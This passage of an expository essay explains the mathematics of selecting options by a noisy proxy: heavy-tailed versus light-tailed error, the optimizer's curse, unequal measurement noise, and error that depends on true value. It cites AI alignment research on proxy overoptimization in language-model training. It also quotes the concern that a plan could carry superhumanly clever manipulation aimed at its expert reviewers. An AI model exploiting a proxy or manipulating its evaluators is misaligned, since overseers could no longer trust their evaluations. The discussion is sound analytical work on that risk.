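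With Student-t error, the advantage fades as scores rise. An error of 9 is 1.5 times as common as an error of 10, but an error of 99 is only 4% more common than an error of 100. At very high scores the reweighting has little effect, so V has almost the same distribution as before selection.

When V is standard normal, a single formula covers all three columns. Write f(t) for the density of scores at t, which measures how common they are, and f′(t) for its slope. Then:

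E[V | U = t] = −f′(t) / f(t)

In words, the expected true value at a given score equals the proportional rate at which the density of scores is falling there. (The density of scores at t is the average of V's bell curve at t − x over all possible errors x. The slope of a standard bell curve at v is −v times its height, so differentiating that average brings out a factor of −V.) If V is normal and the error is Student-t, the density of very high scores falls as the error density does. Andrade and Omey (2012) prove a general version of this in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*: when one part of a sum has a much heavier tail, the density of the sum approaches the density of that part. For 3 degrees of freedom, the error density falls like 1/t⁴, and its proportional rate of decline is 4/t. At a score of 10, that gives an expected true value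 of 0.40, close to the exact value of 0.41.

A threshold rule follows the same pattern, because it averages over all the scores above its cutoff. With Student-t error, the best cutoff is about 2.4, which accepts the top 8% of options and gives an average true value of 0.93. With a cutoff of 10, the rule accepts only about one option in 900, and the average true value falls to 0.30.

In the job test, marking every score down by the same fraction left the ranking unchanged, but here the right correction changes it. An option that scores 10 has a slightly lower expected true value than one that scores 1, and a selector who knew how the errors were distributed would instead choose one that scores about 3.3. The loss comes from choosing the highest score, and a selector with a good model of the error can avoid it by choosing the option with the highest estimated true value.

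Statisticians have long used this behavior deliberately. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (2020) credits a 1973 paper by Dawid with showing formally how an outlying observation automatically loses its influence in a model with heavy-tailed error. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of such results. When a measurement conflicts with what an analyst already believed, a normal model produces a compromise that may be implausible given either one. With a heavy-tailed model, the estimate stays close to one source, and the other counts for less as the conflict grows. O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the proofs don't cover models as complex as those in everyday use.

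### Why a very high total usually has one very large part

In the job test, a very high score most likely reflected both high ability and a lot of luck, unless luck included enormous clerical errors. The normal and Student-t columns show the same contrast. With normal error, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to consist of 5 units of value and 5 of error as of no value and 10 of error. With Student-t error, the combination of no value and 10 units of error is about 20,000 times as likely as 5 of each.

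Probability theorists call a distribution subexponential if two independent draws from it, X₁ and X₂, satisfy

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x grows.

The chance that at least one of two draws exceeds a high level x is about twice the chance that a given one does. So the definition requires the total to exceed x about as often as the larger draw does. Andrade and Omey call this the principle of the single jump. At x = 10, the ratio is already down to 2.3 for the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. For an exponential distribution it is 11 and keeps growing. For a standard normal it is about 100 billion, because two draws of 5 are far more likely than one of 10.

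Subexponential distributions include all those with power-law tails, the log-normal distribution (where the logarithm of the variable is normal), and distributions whose tails fall like e to the power −xᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1. Some heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential, but these are contrived.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* illustrates the switch with error and true value that both have densities proportional to e^(−|x|ᶜ). A high total most likely comes from a mixture of the two if c is above 1, and almost entirely from one of them if c is below 1. When the two distributions are identical and c is one-half, the winner's score is equally likely to be almost all true value or almost all error. By symmetry, its expected true value is still half its score, as in the normal column. A selector who cares only about the average therefore does no worse than in the normal case,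 but about half of the winners have almost no true value.

### When large errors are rarer than under any exponential

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two theorems about threshold selection with independent error. (The paper also has related theorems about training language models.) The favorable theorem requires that

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

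This condition means that the probability of an error above t + 1, divided by the probability of an error above t, falls toward zero as t grows. For a standard normal error, the ratio is about 0.02 at t = 3 and 0.00003 at t = 10. If V has a finite average and no upper limit, the expected true value of accepted options then grows without limit as the cutoff rises, whatever kind of tail V has. The theorem generalizes the result of Gao and colleagues, which covered normal true value with bounded or normal error.

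For any level of true value, say 5, the proof compares options with V below 5 to options with V above 6. The first group needs an error greater than t − 5 to clear the cutoff, while an error of t − 6 is enough for the second. As t rises, an error above t − 5 becomes vanishingly unlikely compared with one above t − 6. Options above 6 may be scarce in the original pool, but their share of it is fixed, while their advantage in clearing the cutoff keeps growing. Eventually almost every accepted option has a true value of at least 5. The few that don't cannot lower the average much, because clearing the cutoff favors the better members of their group too. The same argument works for any other level, so expected true value grows without limit as t rises.

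The theorem doesn't imply that the gains will be large. If V and X are both normal and the error has ten times the standard deviation of the true value, each extra unit of score adds on average only 1/101 of a unit of true value. Higher scores always bring some gain, but a selector might reasonably stop when the gain is too small to justify the effort.

Laplace error does not meet the condition, because its ratio stays at about 0.37 however high the cutoff. It still counts as light-tailed in the usual sense, since its tail falls as fast as an exponential's. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* is therefore slightly too broad when it says in its summary that with light-tailed error "you can go full speed ahead", although the result stated later in the essay requires tails lighter than an exponential. When the error's tail is exactly exponential, the outcome depends on the distribution of V. If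 V is normal, Laplace error produces the plateau in the table. If V follows a Laplace distribution with twice the error's scale, gains continue without limit, because additional true value is then easier to find than additional error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out another boundary case, in which V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Exponential distributions are memoryless, so however much error an option needed to reach the cutoff, the amount by which it overshoots has the same distribution. Once the cutoff is above 1, an accepted option's margin over the cutoff is therefore independent of its true value. Among accepted options, the correlation between the proxy and true value is exactly zero, and expected true value stays constant as the cutoff rises. If the error is small, that constant is below the maximum by about one standard deviation of the error.

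### When the error has the heavier tail

The unfavorable theorem also assumes independence and a finite average for V. It adds two conditions. X must be subexponential, and V must have a sufficiently lighter tail, meaning that for some power p greater than 1,

tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, the expected true value of accepted options returns to the unselected average as the cutoff rises. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" here means only that the selector gets no more true value than a random choice would give.

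The proof starts from the fact that an option with true value v clears the cutoff t with probability P(X > t − v). It then introduces a margin h that grows slowly with t and divides the possible true values into four regions.

- **Below −h.** These options are rare to begin with and need an error even larger than t, so they contribute almost nothing.
- **Between −h and h.** This region contains nearly all the original options. The error's tail is so flat near t that all of them have almost the same chance of clearing the cutoff, and selection leaves their distribution as it was. With Student-t error, a cutoff of 10,000 and a margin of 100, an option at the top of the region is only 6% more likely to clear the cutoff than one at the bottom.
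- **Between h and t − h.** An option here needs a large true value and a large error together. The single-jump principle makes this combination so rare that its contribution vanishes, even though each such option could have a true value of nearly t.
- **Above t − h.** Here true value does nearly all the work. This happens much less often than a large error, because V's tail is lighter.

Only the second region matters in the limit, and its average is the original average of V.

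The fourth region explains why V's tail has to be lighter by more than a factor of t. Options in this region have a true value of about t, so even rare ones could keep the average high. Suppose the chance of an error above t falls like 1/t³ and the chance of a true value above t falls like 1/t³·⁵. The error has the heavier tail, so at high cutoffs almost every accepted option passes because of error. The fraction that passes because of true value falls like 1/√t, but each of those options is worth about t, so expected true value grows like √t. A heavier-tailed error is therefore not enough to make selection fail. With power laws, the error's exponent has to be smaller than the true value's by more than 1.

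El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same rise and fall with a power-law error and a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the cutoff rose, expected true value climbed, dropped sharply, then returned to the unselected average. During the drop, proxy and true value were negatively correlated among accepted options. Options with low true value need larger errors to reach the cutoff, and with a power-law error, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot. Accepted options with low true value therefore tend to have the highest scores. In the worst case, the correlation among accepted options can fall to about −0.5 even though the proxy is nearly perfect across the whole pool.

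They also tried log-normal error. In their numerical results, expected true value appeared to rise, fall, and then rise again to a new high, but they cautioned that the computations might not be reliable. Log-normal error is subexponential and a true value that cannot exceed 1 has no tail, so the theorem by Kwa and colleagues applies and any second rise must be temporary.

A selector can't work out when to stop from limits alone. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection from pools of up to 65,536 options, repeating it 100 times at each size. In nearly all the settings, true value had twice the standard deviation of the error, so the overall correlation between proxy and true value was about 0.89. With normal error, the winner's true value kept rising as the pools grew. They also paired three heavy-tailed errors (log-normal and two Student-t distributions) with two distributions of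 true value. In five of the six combinations, the winner's true value began to fall once pools reached a size somewhere between about 100 and 1,000. In the sixth, where true value also had a fairly heavy tail, it kept rising until nearly the largest pools. With Lévy-distributed error, whose tail is so heavy that its average is infinite, selection achieved almost nothing at any pool size.

These turning points come much later than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb suggests. They warn that with heavy-tailed error, accepting a smaller fraction of options than √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive, where r is the correlation across the whole pool. This is about half the pool at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. They derived the rule for a small error and a true value with a fixed maximum, and it doesn't carry over well to other cases. In the Student-t column of the table, the correlation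 is 0.5, so the rule gives a fraction above 100%, which would rule out any selection, yet the best cutoff accepts only 8%. In their own calculations where true value and error both followed power laws, and the error was small but heavier-tailed, the harmful effect appeared only when about one option in four million was accepted.

Real errors usually have a maximum size, so they cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues argue that an error can still be heavy-tailed in effect if it gets large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range. For example, if the Student-t error in the table could not exceed 100, only true value could raise a score past that point, so the favorable result would eventually apply. But expected true value would begin to recover only at scores near 100, which about one option in ten million would reach.

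Heavy tails help the selector when they belong to the true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that the unfavorable theorem also holds with V and X swapped. If true value has the sufficiently heavier tail, the expected error returns to its ordinary average and all the selection pressure goes into true value. If V has the Student-t distribution and X the normal one, an option that scores 10 has an expected true value of 9.59. Regression to the mean almost disappears, so the selector can trust the highest scores almost fully. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result for power laws agrees, since the correlation among accepted options then rises to 1. A selector who doesn't know how heavy V's tail is can't rely on this, so the essay recommends making the error light-tailed to be safe.

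### A floor under independent error

However heavy the error's tail, independent error can't make selection worse than choosing at random. The reason is the one that made selection useful in the job test: at any one level of luck, abler applicants are more likely to pass. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical follow-up to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, turns this into a short proof. An option with error x clears the cutoff t only if its true value is at least t − x, and requiring V to be at least some amount can only raise its average or leave it alone. Since x carries no other information about V,

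E[V | V ≥ t − x] ≥ E[V]

for every x that allows an option to pass. The accepted options are a mixture of such groups, one for each possible error, and every group averages at least E[V]. The whole mixture therefore does too:

E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V]

The proof holds whatever the tails of either distribution look like, and the error doesn't have to average zero. It also covers best-of-n selection, because the winner's score must reach a cutoff set by the best of the other options. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a Goodhart effect strong when the expected true value falls to its minimum. The proof implies that this can happen only if the error depends on the true value or every option is equally good.

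The floor holds for rules that accept everything above a cutoff, but not for rules that select a particular score. Suppose the true value V is standard normal and the error is zero, except that one option in a hundred gets 10 extra points by mistake. An option that scores exactly 6 could have a true value of 6 and no error, or a true value of −4 and the extra points. The second explanation is more than 200 times as likely, so the expected true value is close to −4. Accepting everything above 6 is still safe, because that includes every option with the extra points and a true value above −4, and these average slightly above zero.

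Harder selection can also do worse than softer selection despite the floor. With Student-t error, raising the cutoff from 2.4 to 10 cuts average true value from 0.93 to 0.30, and the selector has to search about 70 times as many options for each one accepted. The floor limits the damage compared with doing nothing, but harder selection can still lose most of the gain from moderate selection.

### Heavy tails that leave the straight line intact

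Heavy tails don't by themselves break the linear rule. Suppose we draw V and X from a joint normal distribution and divide both by the same random number, which is occasionally so small that both become huge. If the divisor follows a particular distribution, the result is a multivariate Student-t distribution. Ding (2016), in *On the Conditional Distribution of the Multivariate t Distribution*, gives a short proof that the average of one component given another still lies on the ordinary regression line. For any fixed divisor, the pair is jointly normal, and dividing both by the same number doesn't change the slope. Every divisor therefore gives the same line, and so does an average over them.

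The multivariate Student-t is an elliptical distribution, meaning that its lines of equal density are ellipses, like those in the scatter plot of the normal case. For every elliptical distribution, E[V | U = t] is a straight line in t whenever that average exists. With 3 degrees of freedom and equal spread in V and X, an option that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5, the same as with normal error.

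This doesn't contradict the unfavorable theorem, because V and X aren't independent here. No elliptical distribution except the normal has independent components. The shared divisor makes true value more likely to be far from average when the error is large, and it gives both parts equally heavy tails. Independence matters even when the tails are equally heavy. If V has half the spread of X, the elliptical version gives a fifth of a unit of true value for each unit of score, at every score. Independent Student-t variables with the same spreads would give only a ninth at the far extreme.

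The average true value at a given score is the same as in the normal case, but the risk of choosing a bad option is higher. Ding shows that the spread of likely true values widens as the score becomes more extreme, whereas in the normal case it stays the same. In the example with equal spreads, an option that scores 10 has about a 6% chance of having a below-average true value, compared with about one in a trillion under the normal model. Selecting for even higher scores keeps raising the average true value but barely reduces the 6% risk, because the spread grows in proportion to the expected value.

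With one degree of freedom (the Cauchy distribution), the tails are so heavy that V has no average. The average of V at any exact score still exists and still lies on the line, but the average of V over all scores above a cutoff doesn't exist, because those scores have no finite average.

A shared multiplier is a plausible assumption. If ambitious plans are both more consequential and harder to evaluate, as Kwa and Thomas suspect, V and X will spread out together. But the straight line requires the multiplier to stretch both by the same factor. If ambition widens the errors more than the differences in true value, the highest scores will again come mostly from error.

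## What changes when some measurements are noisier than others?

In every pool so far, all the errors came from one distribution, which the selector knew. Real selectors often compare a careful measurement of one option with a rough measurement of another, and may not know which is which.

In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called the familiar gap between a winner's score and its true value the "optimizer's curse". Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option gets, on average, 0.85 less than expected. With thirty such options, the average shortfall is about 2.

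The shortfall shrinks slowly as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculate it for three evenly spaced options in a correction to their paper. With a gap of 1 between neighbors, the selector finds the best option 73% of the time but still gets 0.54 less than expected, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. The original numbers match the difference between the winning estimate and the value of the best option, which leaves out the extra loss when the selector picks one of the others.

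The same bias can accumulate in a plan. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes a decision tree in which chance leads to one of several situations, each with its own choice between two options. If a planner values each situation at the higher of its two estimates, the planner will overestimate the value of the whole tree. Averaging over many situations doesn't cancel the biases, because they are all upward. Gelman stresses that the choices themselves may still be good.

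### Correct first, then choose

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, is to rank options by E[V | U], their expected true value given the score. To calculate this, the selector uses Bayes' rule to combine each score with a prior, which describes how true values are spread before measurement. If true values and measurement errors are both normally distributed, this means multiplying each score's distance from the average by the shrinkage factor.

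If the prior is right, picking the highest corrected estimate doesn't bring the curse back. One reader of that essay objected that it should, since the correction only produces a new batch of estimates. But a corrected estimate is correct on average among options with the same score, whereas a raw score is unbiased in the sense that it is correct on average among options with the same true value. The selector chooses by looking at scores, so the choice can't bias the corrected estimates.

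A wrong prior removes this guarantee. Suppose a selector believes that true values have a standard deviation of 1, but the actual figure is 0.5. The selector measures a thousand options with a noise of 1 (here and below, "noise" means the standard deviation of the error). It will expect the winner to be worth 1.81, but the winner will be worth 0.72 on average.

In the job test, every score was equally noisy, so the correction lowered expectations but did not change the ranking. When noise levels differ, the correction can change which option to choose. Another reader gave the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with its number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls. The first box's dice have only one side, so its label of 50 is exact. The other nine boxes use 20-sided dice, and their labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The first box is the best choice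 because the other nine each hold 45 coins, including the one labeled 60.

A selector could have suspected this from the labels alone. The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 72, of which the dice alone would produce 66.5. That leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so the shrinkage factor is about 0.07. The box marked 60 should therefore hold about 49 coins, slightly fewer than the box marked 50. This is a simple hierarchical model, which estimates the prior from the whole set of measurements. Smith and Winkler used the same approach, as did Gelman and two colleagues in a paper a year later. Nine boxes give only a rough estimate of the prior, but it's enough to show that the label of 60 is unreliable.

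### Two thousand trials

A 2023 example by Eric Neyman shows how large the effect can be. A government runs trials of 2,000 health treatments, whose true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half the trials are precise, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and half are small and rough, with a noise standard deviation of 3. The shrinkage factor is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for the precise trials and 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 for the rough ones.

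The best raw score will be around 10.2 among the rough trials and 4.6 among the precise ones. Correction reverses the order, giving the top rough trial an expected quality of 1.02 and the top precise trial 2.29.

If the government has money for ten treatments and chooses by raw score, all ten will almost certainly come from the rough trials, and their average quality will be about 0.84. If it chooses by corrected estimate, it will pick ten from the precise trials, with an average quality of about 1.9. A rough trial would need a raw score of about 16.5 to make the second list, which happens about once in ten million trials.

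Even if the treatments in the rough trials are better on average, the top scorer among them can still be a worse pick than the top scorer from the precise trials. Suppose their average quality is 1 instead of 0. Rough scores should then shrink toward 1, so the top scorer of the thousand has an expected quality of about 2.02, still below the 2.29 for the top scorer from the precise trials. This happens because picking the best option requires measurements that can tell the options apart, and the rough trials barely do.

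The correction raises bad results as well as lowering good ones, so it isn't a general penalty on noisy measurements. A treatment that scores −4 has an expected quality of −2 if the trial was precise, but −0.4 if it was rough.

### When nobody knows which trials were rough

Published results often don't reveal how noisy a study really was, since much of the noise comes from its methods and circumstances instead of its sample size. Suppose a selector knows only that half of the 2,000 trials were precise and half were rough. The score then has to serve as evidence about the treatment and about the trial. If p is the chance that a trial with score U was precise, Bayes' rule gives

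p = 1 / (1 + 0.447 × e^(U²/5))

expected quality = U × (0.1 + 0.4p)

As the score rises, p falls, because precise trials rarely produce extreme results. The table shows how this affects expected quality. Its last column uses a log-normal distribution of noise instead of the two levels. The median noise is 2, and about two-thirds of trials fall between 1 and 4.

| Score | Chance the trial was precise | Expected quality, two noise levels | Expected quality, log-normal noise levels |
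|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 2.8 | 32% | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 4.5 | 4% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 10 | Almost zero | 1.00 | 0.34 |

With two noise levels, expected quality rises to 0.64 at a score of 2.6, falls to 0.52 at 4.5, and returns to 0.64 at about 6.4. It falls because a higher score makes it more likely that the trial was a noisy one, and this outweighs the extra evidence that the treatment is good. Past the dip, the trial is almost certainly noisy, so a higher score hardly changes that probability, and expected quality rises by 0.1 for each point.

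With log-normal noise levels, expected quality peaks at 0.57 when the score is about 2.8, then keeps falling as scores rise. A treatment needs a quality of at least 0.67 to be in the top quarter, and no score implies an expected quality that high. If the selector instead picked four treatments at random, there would be about a 74% chance that at least one had a quality above 0.57.

Each error in these examples is normally distributed. The trouble comes from mixing errors with different spreads, which produces a heavier tail than a single normal distribution with the same overall spread. In the pool with two noise levels, the errors have a standard deviation of 2.24, and an error above 9 occurs about once in 1,500 trials. A single normal distribution with that standard deviation would produce one about once in 35,000 trials.

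With two noise levels, the pooled error has a heavier tail than a bell curve only over a limited range, because the most extreme errors all come from the noisier trials and follow their bell curve. If the noise levels instead follow a log-normal distribution, they have no upper limit, so a higher score always suggests a noisier trial. The pooled error is then heavy-tailed in the strict sense, like the Student-t errors earlier, and the theorem about subexponential error applies.

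Information about noise can improve a choice as much as information about the options. When trials have two noise levels and the selector doesn't know which trials are noisier, the best choice is the treatment with the highest raw score, which has an expected quality of about 1. Knowing which trials were precise raises the expected quality of the best choice to about 2.3, without any new measurements of the treatments.

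### Extreme success as a warning

The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu found a similar pattern in 2012, when they asked whether the most successful performers are the most skilled. They simulated five million players in a game of 50 rounds, each ending in success or failure. According to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, each player drew a level of skill and a level of dependence, which set how much one round's result raised the chance of the same result in the next. The most skilled players averaged about 40 successes, and those who succeeded in all 50 rounds were less skilled.

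In this game, a perfect score is better evidence of dependence between rounds than of skill. A player with a 90% chance of success in every round and no dependence will get a perfect score about once in 200 games. A player with only a 50% chance in the first round but complete dependence, so that every later round repeats the first, will get one half the time. Dependence corresponds to the unknown noise level here, because it makes the luck of the first round count 50 times.

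Denrell and Liu also tested whether people allow for this. Observers judged the performers' skill, with clear feedback and a reward for accuracy. Liu reports in the University of Warwick press release that 58% still thought the most successful performers were the most skilled. The release also recommends higher taxes on the richest and rewards for the "second best". A simulated game is weak support for either policy, because its result depends on how much skill and dependence vary. *A normative theory of luck* (2023), which Liu co-wrote, explains that the model assumes skill varies less than dependence does.

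The same paper examines 8,297 acts in the US music charts between 1980 and 2008. After a top 20 single, an act's next single peaked no higher than 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. This fits the model, though the next single's position measures popularity, which depends only partly on talent.

The model also requires that evaluators not know how strong the dependence is. In *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, Denrell and Liu consider markets where everyone knows that early popularity matters a great deal. The top sellers in these markets are the best on average, but in the middle of the range, higher sales can indicate lower quality. A product with middling sales probably had a lucky start but failed to build on it, while some products that sold less were good but unlucky. Denrell and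 Liu found this dip among action and adventure films, whose audience ratings rose, fell and rose again as ticket sales increased. Dramas, which open in far fewer theaters, showed no dip.

### Measuring again

A selector who can't find out how noisy each measurement was may still be able to repeat the measurement. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms, in which each new firm had a 50% chance of being skilled. A firm's performance was its skill plus luck, and in each period new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. In one version, each firm drew its luck once and kept it for life. When luck was normally distributed, the skilled share of firms kept rising. When luck followed a very heavy-tailed Student-t distribution, the skilled share rose at first and then fell back to about 50%, so firms that had survived 100 periods were less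 likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

When firms drew new luck every period, the skilled share rose throughout, even with the heavy-tailed distribution. A firm with permanent luck survives 100 periods by having one enormous score, while a firm with changing luck has to score above a fairly modest threshold 100 separate times, and skill helps each time. Retesting the leading candidates can work similarly without any model of the noise, if the new test doesn't have the same errors as the old one.

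### If the best options are far better than the rest

One reader replied to Neyman that the example depends on true quality and noise having roughly the same spread. If quality had a standard deviation of 10, the shrinkage factors would be 0.99 for the precise trials and 0.92 for the rough ones, and raw scores would be a good guide to quality. The reader believed that the quality of real interventions is heavy-tailed, with the best many times better than the average, while the noise in a trial's average result is close to normal and shrinks as the sample grows. If so, noise would hardly matter among the top interventions.

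If true quality follows the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the favorable case from the heavy-tail results holds even for the rough trials. A treatment that scores 30 in a rough trial then has an expected quality of just under 29, compared with 3 in Neyman's example.

Neyman answered that the log-normal distribution described a reader's uncertainty about how noisy each trial was, and that real trials are too messy for a reader to know their noise levels well. The noise might also grow in proportion to the effect being measured. In that case, heavy-tailed quality would produce heavy-tailed error, and the error would depend on the true value.

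## What changes when the error depends on the true value?

If noise grows with the effect being measured, as Neyman suspected, then knowing an option's true value helps predict its error. When error is independent of true value, accepting everything above a cutoff is guaranteed to do at least as well as choosing at random. Dependence removes that guarantee. How much this matters depends on the kind of dependence, and little changes if true value and error are jointly normal.

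### Correlated normal errors

Write a for Var(V), b for Var(X) and c for Cov(V,X), which was zero in the job test. The covariance of the proxy and true value is then a + c, and the variance of the proxy is a + b + 2c. Accepted options bunch just above a high cutoff m, so the straight-line formula gives

average true value ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The denominator is a variance and can't be negative, so the sign depends on a + c. Harder selection raises true value when a + c is positive and lowers it when a + c is negative.

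The ratio c/a is the average change in error for each extra unit of true value. If it is −0.3, an applicant with ten more points of ability has three points less luck on average, and so scores seven points higher. The test understates differences in ability, but abler people still tend to score higher. Abler applicants score lower on average only when c/a is below −1, and an employer who picks the top scorer then tends to get a less able applicant.

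When errors are normal and correlated with the true value V, the proxy always equals (1 + c/a) × V plus noise that is independent of V. If 1 + c/a is positive, the correlation amounts to a change of units, because dividing every score by 1 + c/a keeps the ranking the same and gives the true value plus independent noise. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* mentions this rescaling in a footnote.

The units still affect how disappointing the winner is. Suppose a test records only half of each difference in ability, then adds luck with a standard deviation of 3 points. If ability has its usual standard deviation of 10, an applicant who scores 10 points above average has an expected ability 14.7 points above average. A winner with that score is expected to be better than the score, because halving the difference in ability lowers the score by more than luck is expected to raise it.

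Majka and El-Mhamdi, who derive the high-cutoff formula for correlated normal errors, require a to be greater than b. This condition guarantees that selection helps, because c can never be below −√(ab), but selection can also help without it. In the noisier job test, for example, luck had three times the variance of ability, and harder selection would still have helped unless the correlation between ability and luck was below −0.58.

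A positive correlation between ability and luck even makes the choice better. If the two vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the best scorer of a thousand has an expected ability of 78, compared with 73 if they are independent. With a correlation of −0.5, it is 66. Such correlations can arise when a third factor affects both, for example when good schooling raises ability and also teaches exam technique. Statisticians call this confounding, and it can do more harm outside the normal model. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) distinguishes confounding from two other causal structures and concludes that a system that learns without accounting for such structures can end up with a proxy misaligned with its goal.

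### When only the middling options are noisy

Independence cannot be replaced with the weaker condition that errors average zero at every level of true value and that large errors are very rare. In Thomas Kwa's counterexample, true value is standard normal. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other options have no error.

The errors average zero at every true value, their tails are as light as a normal distribution's, and the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.52. The table compares the average true value of accepted options with the average the selector would get if every option's error had variance 4.

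| Cutoff | Only middling options noisy | Every option equally noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.09 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.05 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20.01 |

An option outside the noisy band can clear a cutoff of 10 only if its true value is at least 10, which happens about once in 10²³ draws. An option with a true value of 1 needs an error of 9, or 4.5 standard deviations, which happens about once in 300,000 draws. Almost every accepted option therefore comes from the noisy band, and within the band the options closest to 1 need the smallest errors. As the cutoff rises, the true values of the accepted options concentrate at 1.

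Kwa gave the limit as 0, but it is 1. Kwa's point still holds, because expected true value no longer grows without bound as it does when every option is equally noisy. The slow recovery at high cutoffs has little practical use because a cutoff of 10 already accepts only about one option in 2.3 million. A selector with a realistic number of options would mostly see the fall from 0.74 to 0.32.

Oddly, this example starts from a case where selection works and makes it fail by removing error from the best options. Kwa concluded that selection's success with light-tailed errors is fragile and happens for the wrong reason. When error is independent of true value, excellent options get lucky as often as mediocre ones, and a very high score usually requires both excellence and luck. If the excellent options are measured perfectly, only the mediocre ones can still score above their true value.

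Things get worse if the same errors instead affect only options with a true value between −2 and −1. The proxy looks much better than before, with a correlation of 0.80 with true value, but the average true value of accepted options falls from 1.57 at a cutoff of 2 to 0.53 at 3 and −0.97 at 4. At higher cutoffs it falls somewhat below −1, then slowly climbs back toward −1. A selector who accepts the top one in 1,800 does worse than someone choosing at random, even though the errors are light-tailed and unbiased. The noisy options take over the top of the list, as the rough trials did, but these options are bad, while the treatments in rough trials were no worse than the others.

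### An unbiased test that picks the worst

In that example, hard selection can't push the average below −2, because no noisy option is worth less than that. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes an exercise to find an unbiased proxy for which hard selection lowers true value without limit. Drake Thomas and Kwa published an answer in their technical follow-up.

True value follows the Laplace distribution with scale 1. Options worth zero or more have no error. For an option with a negative value v, the error is either v² − v or −(v² − v), with equal probability. An option worth −10 therefore scores either 100 or −120, for an average of −10.

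An option can clear a cutoff t in two ways. It can have a true value of at least t, which has probability ½e^(−t), or it can have a true value of −√t or lower and come up heads, which has probability ¼e^(−√t). For large t the second is far more likely. For example, an option clears a cutoff of 100 if its true value is at least 100, or if its true value is −10 or lower and the coin comes up heads.

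With a cutoff of 1, the average true value of accepted options is 0.67, so mild selection helps. The average falls to −1.3 at a cutoff of 4, −3.9 at 9 and −11 at 100. Across the whole pool, the correlation between proxy and true value is about 0.31, so a selector who checked only for bias and a positive correlation would find nothing wrong. Thomas and Kwa point out that a similar construction works for any true value that has a finite average and no lower limit.

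The errors in this construction get larger as options get worse, but checking that the error's variance never exceeds 1 at any true value wouldn't rule out the problem either. Thomas and Kwa leave this case as a further exercise, and one solution is as follows. For an option with negative true value v, let L = v² − v, and let the error be L with probability 1/(1 + L²) and −1/L otherwise. The error then has mean zero and variance exactly 1. An option worth −10 now scores 100 only about once in 12,000 tries, but options worth −10 that score 100 are still much more common than options worth 100. With a cutoff of 100, the accepted options have an average true value of about −10.7. However, only about one option in 700 million reaches that cutoff, so limiting the variance at least means that the damage takes stronger selection to appear.

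Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which true value follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the true value. As selection gets stricter, expected true value falls from 1 to 0, which is the outcome they call strong.

Such a fall can occur when worse options have heavier-tailed errors. Suppose errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance that an error is larger than x is 1/x^(3+v) for an option of true value v. An option worth 0 is then nearly a hundred times as likely to clear a cutoff of 100 as an option worth 1. The average true value of accepted options falls from 0.18 at that cutoff to 0.10 at a cutoff of 10,000. An extra unit of true value greatly reduces an option's chance of passing here, whereas it barely changed that chance with the earlier power-law errors.

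### Smiling faces and persuasive plans

These examples are artificial, but so may be the assumption that the error is independent of the true value. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), called that assumption implausible in her review of Thomas and Kwa's work, though she praised them for using real mathematics on the question.

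She argues that a proxy usually fails in some domains and not in others. It tracks true value well in the ordinary cases that led people to choose it, but elsewhere the two may be unrelated or even move in opposite directions. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans. An expert who reads a research proposal normally forms a sound opinion of it, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. She doesn't expect such errors to behave like independent noise.

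This can happen suddenly, as a small model shows. Suppose 9,999 options in 10,000 are ordinary, with a standard normal true value and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other option is of a strange kind whose true values average −3. The scores of strange options are unrelated to their true values and have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.

| Cutoff | Strange options among those accepted | Average true value |
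|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 11% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 80% | −1.6 |
| 6 | 99.7% | −3.0 |

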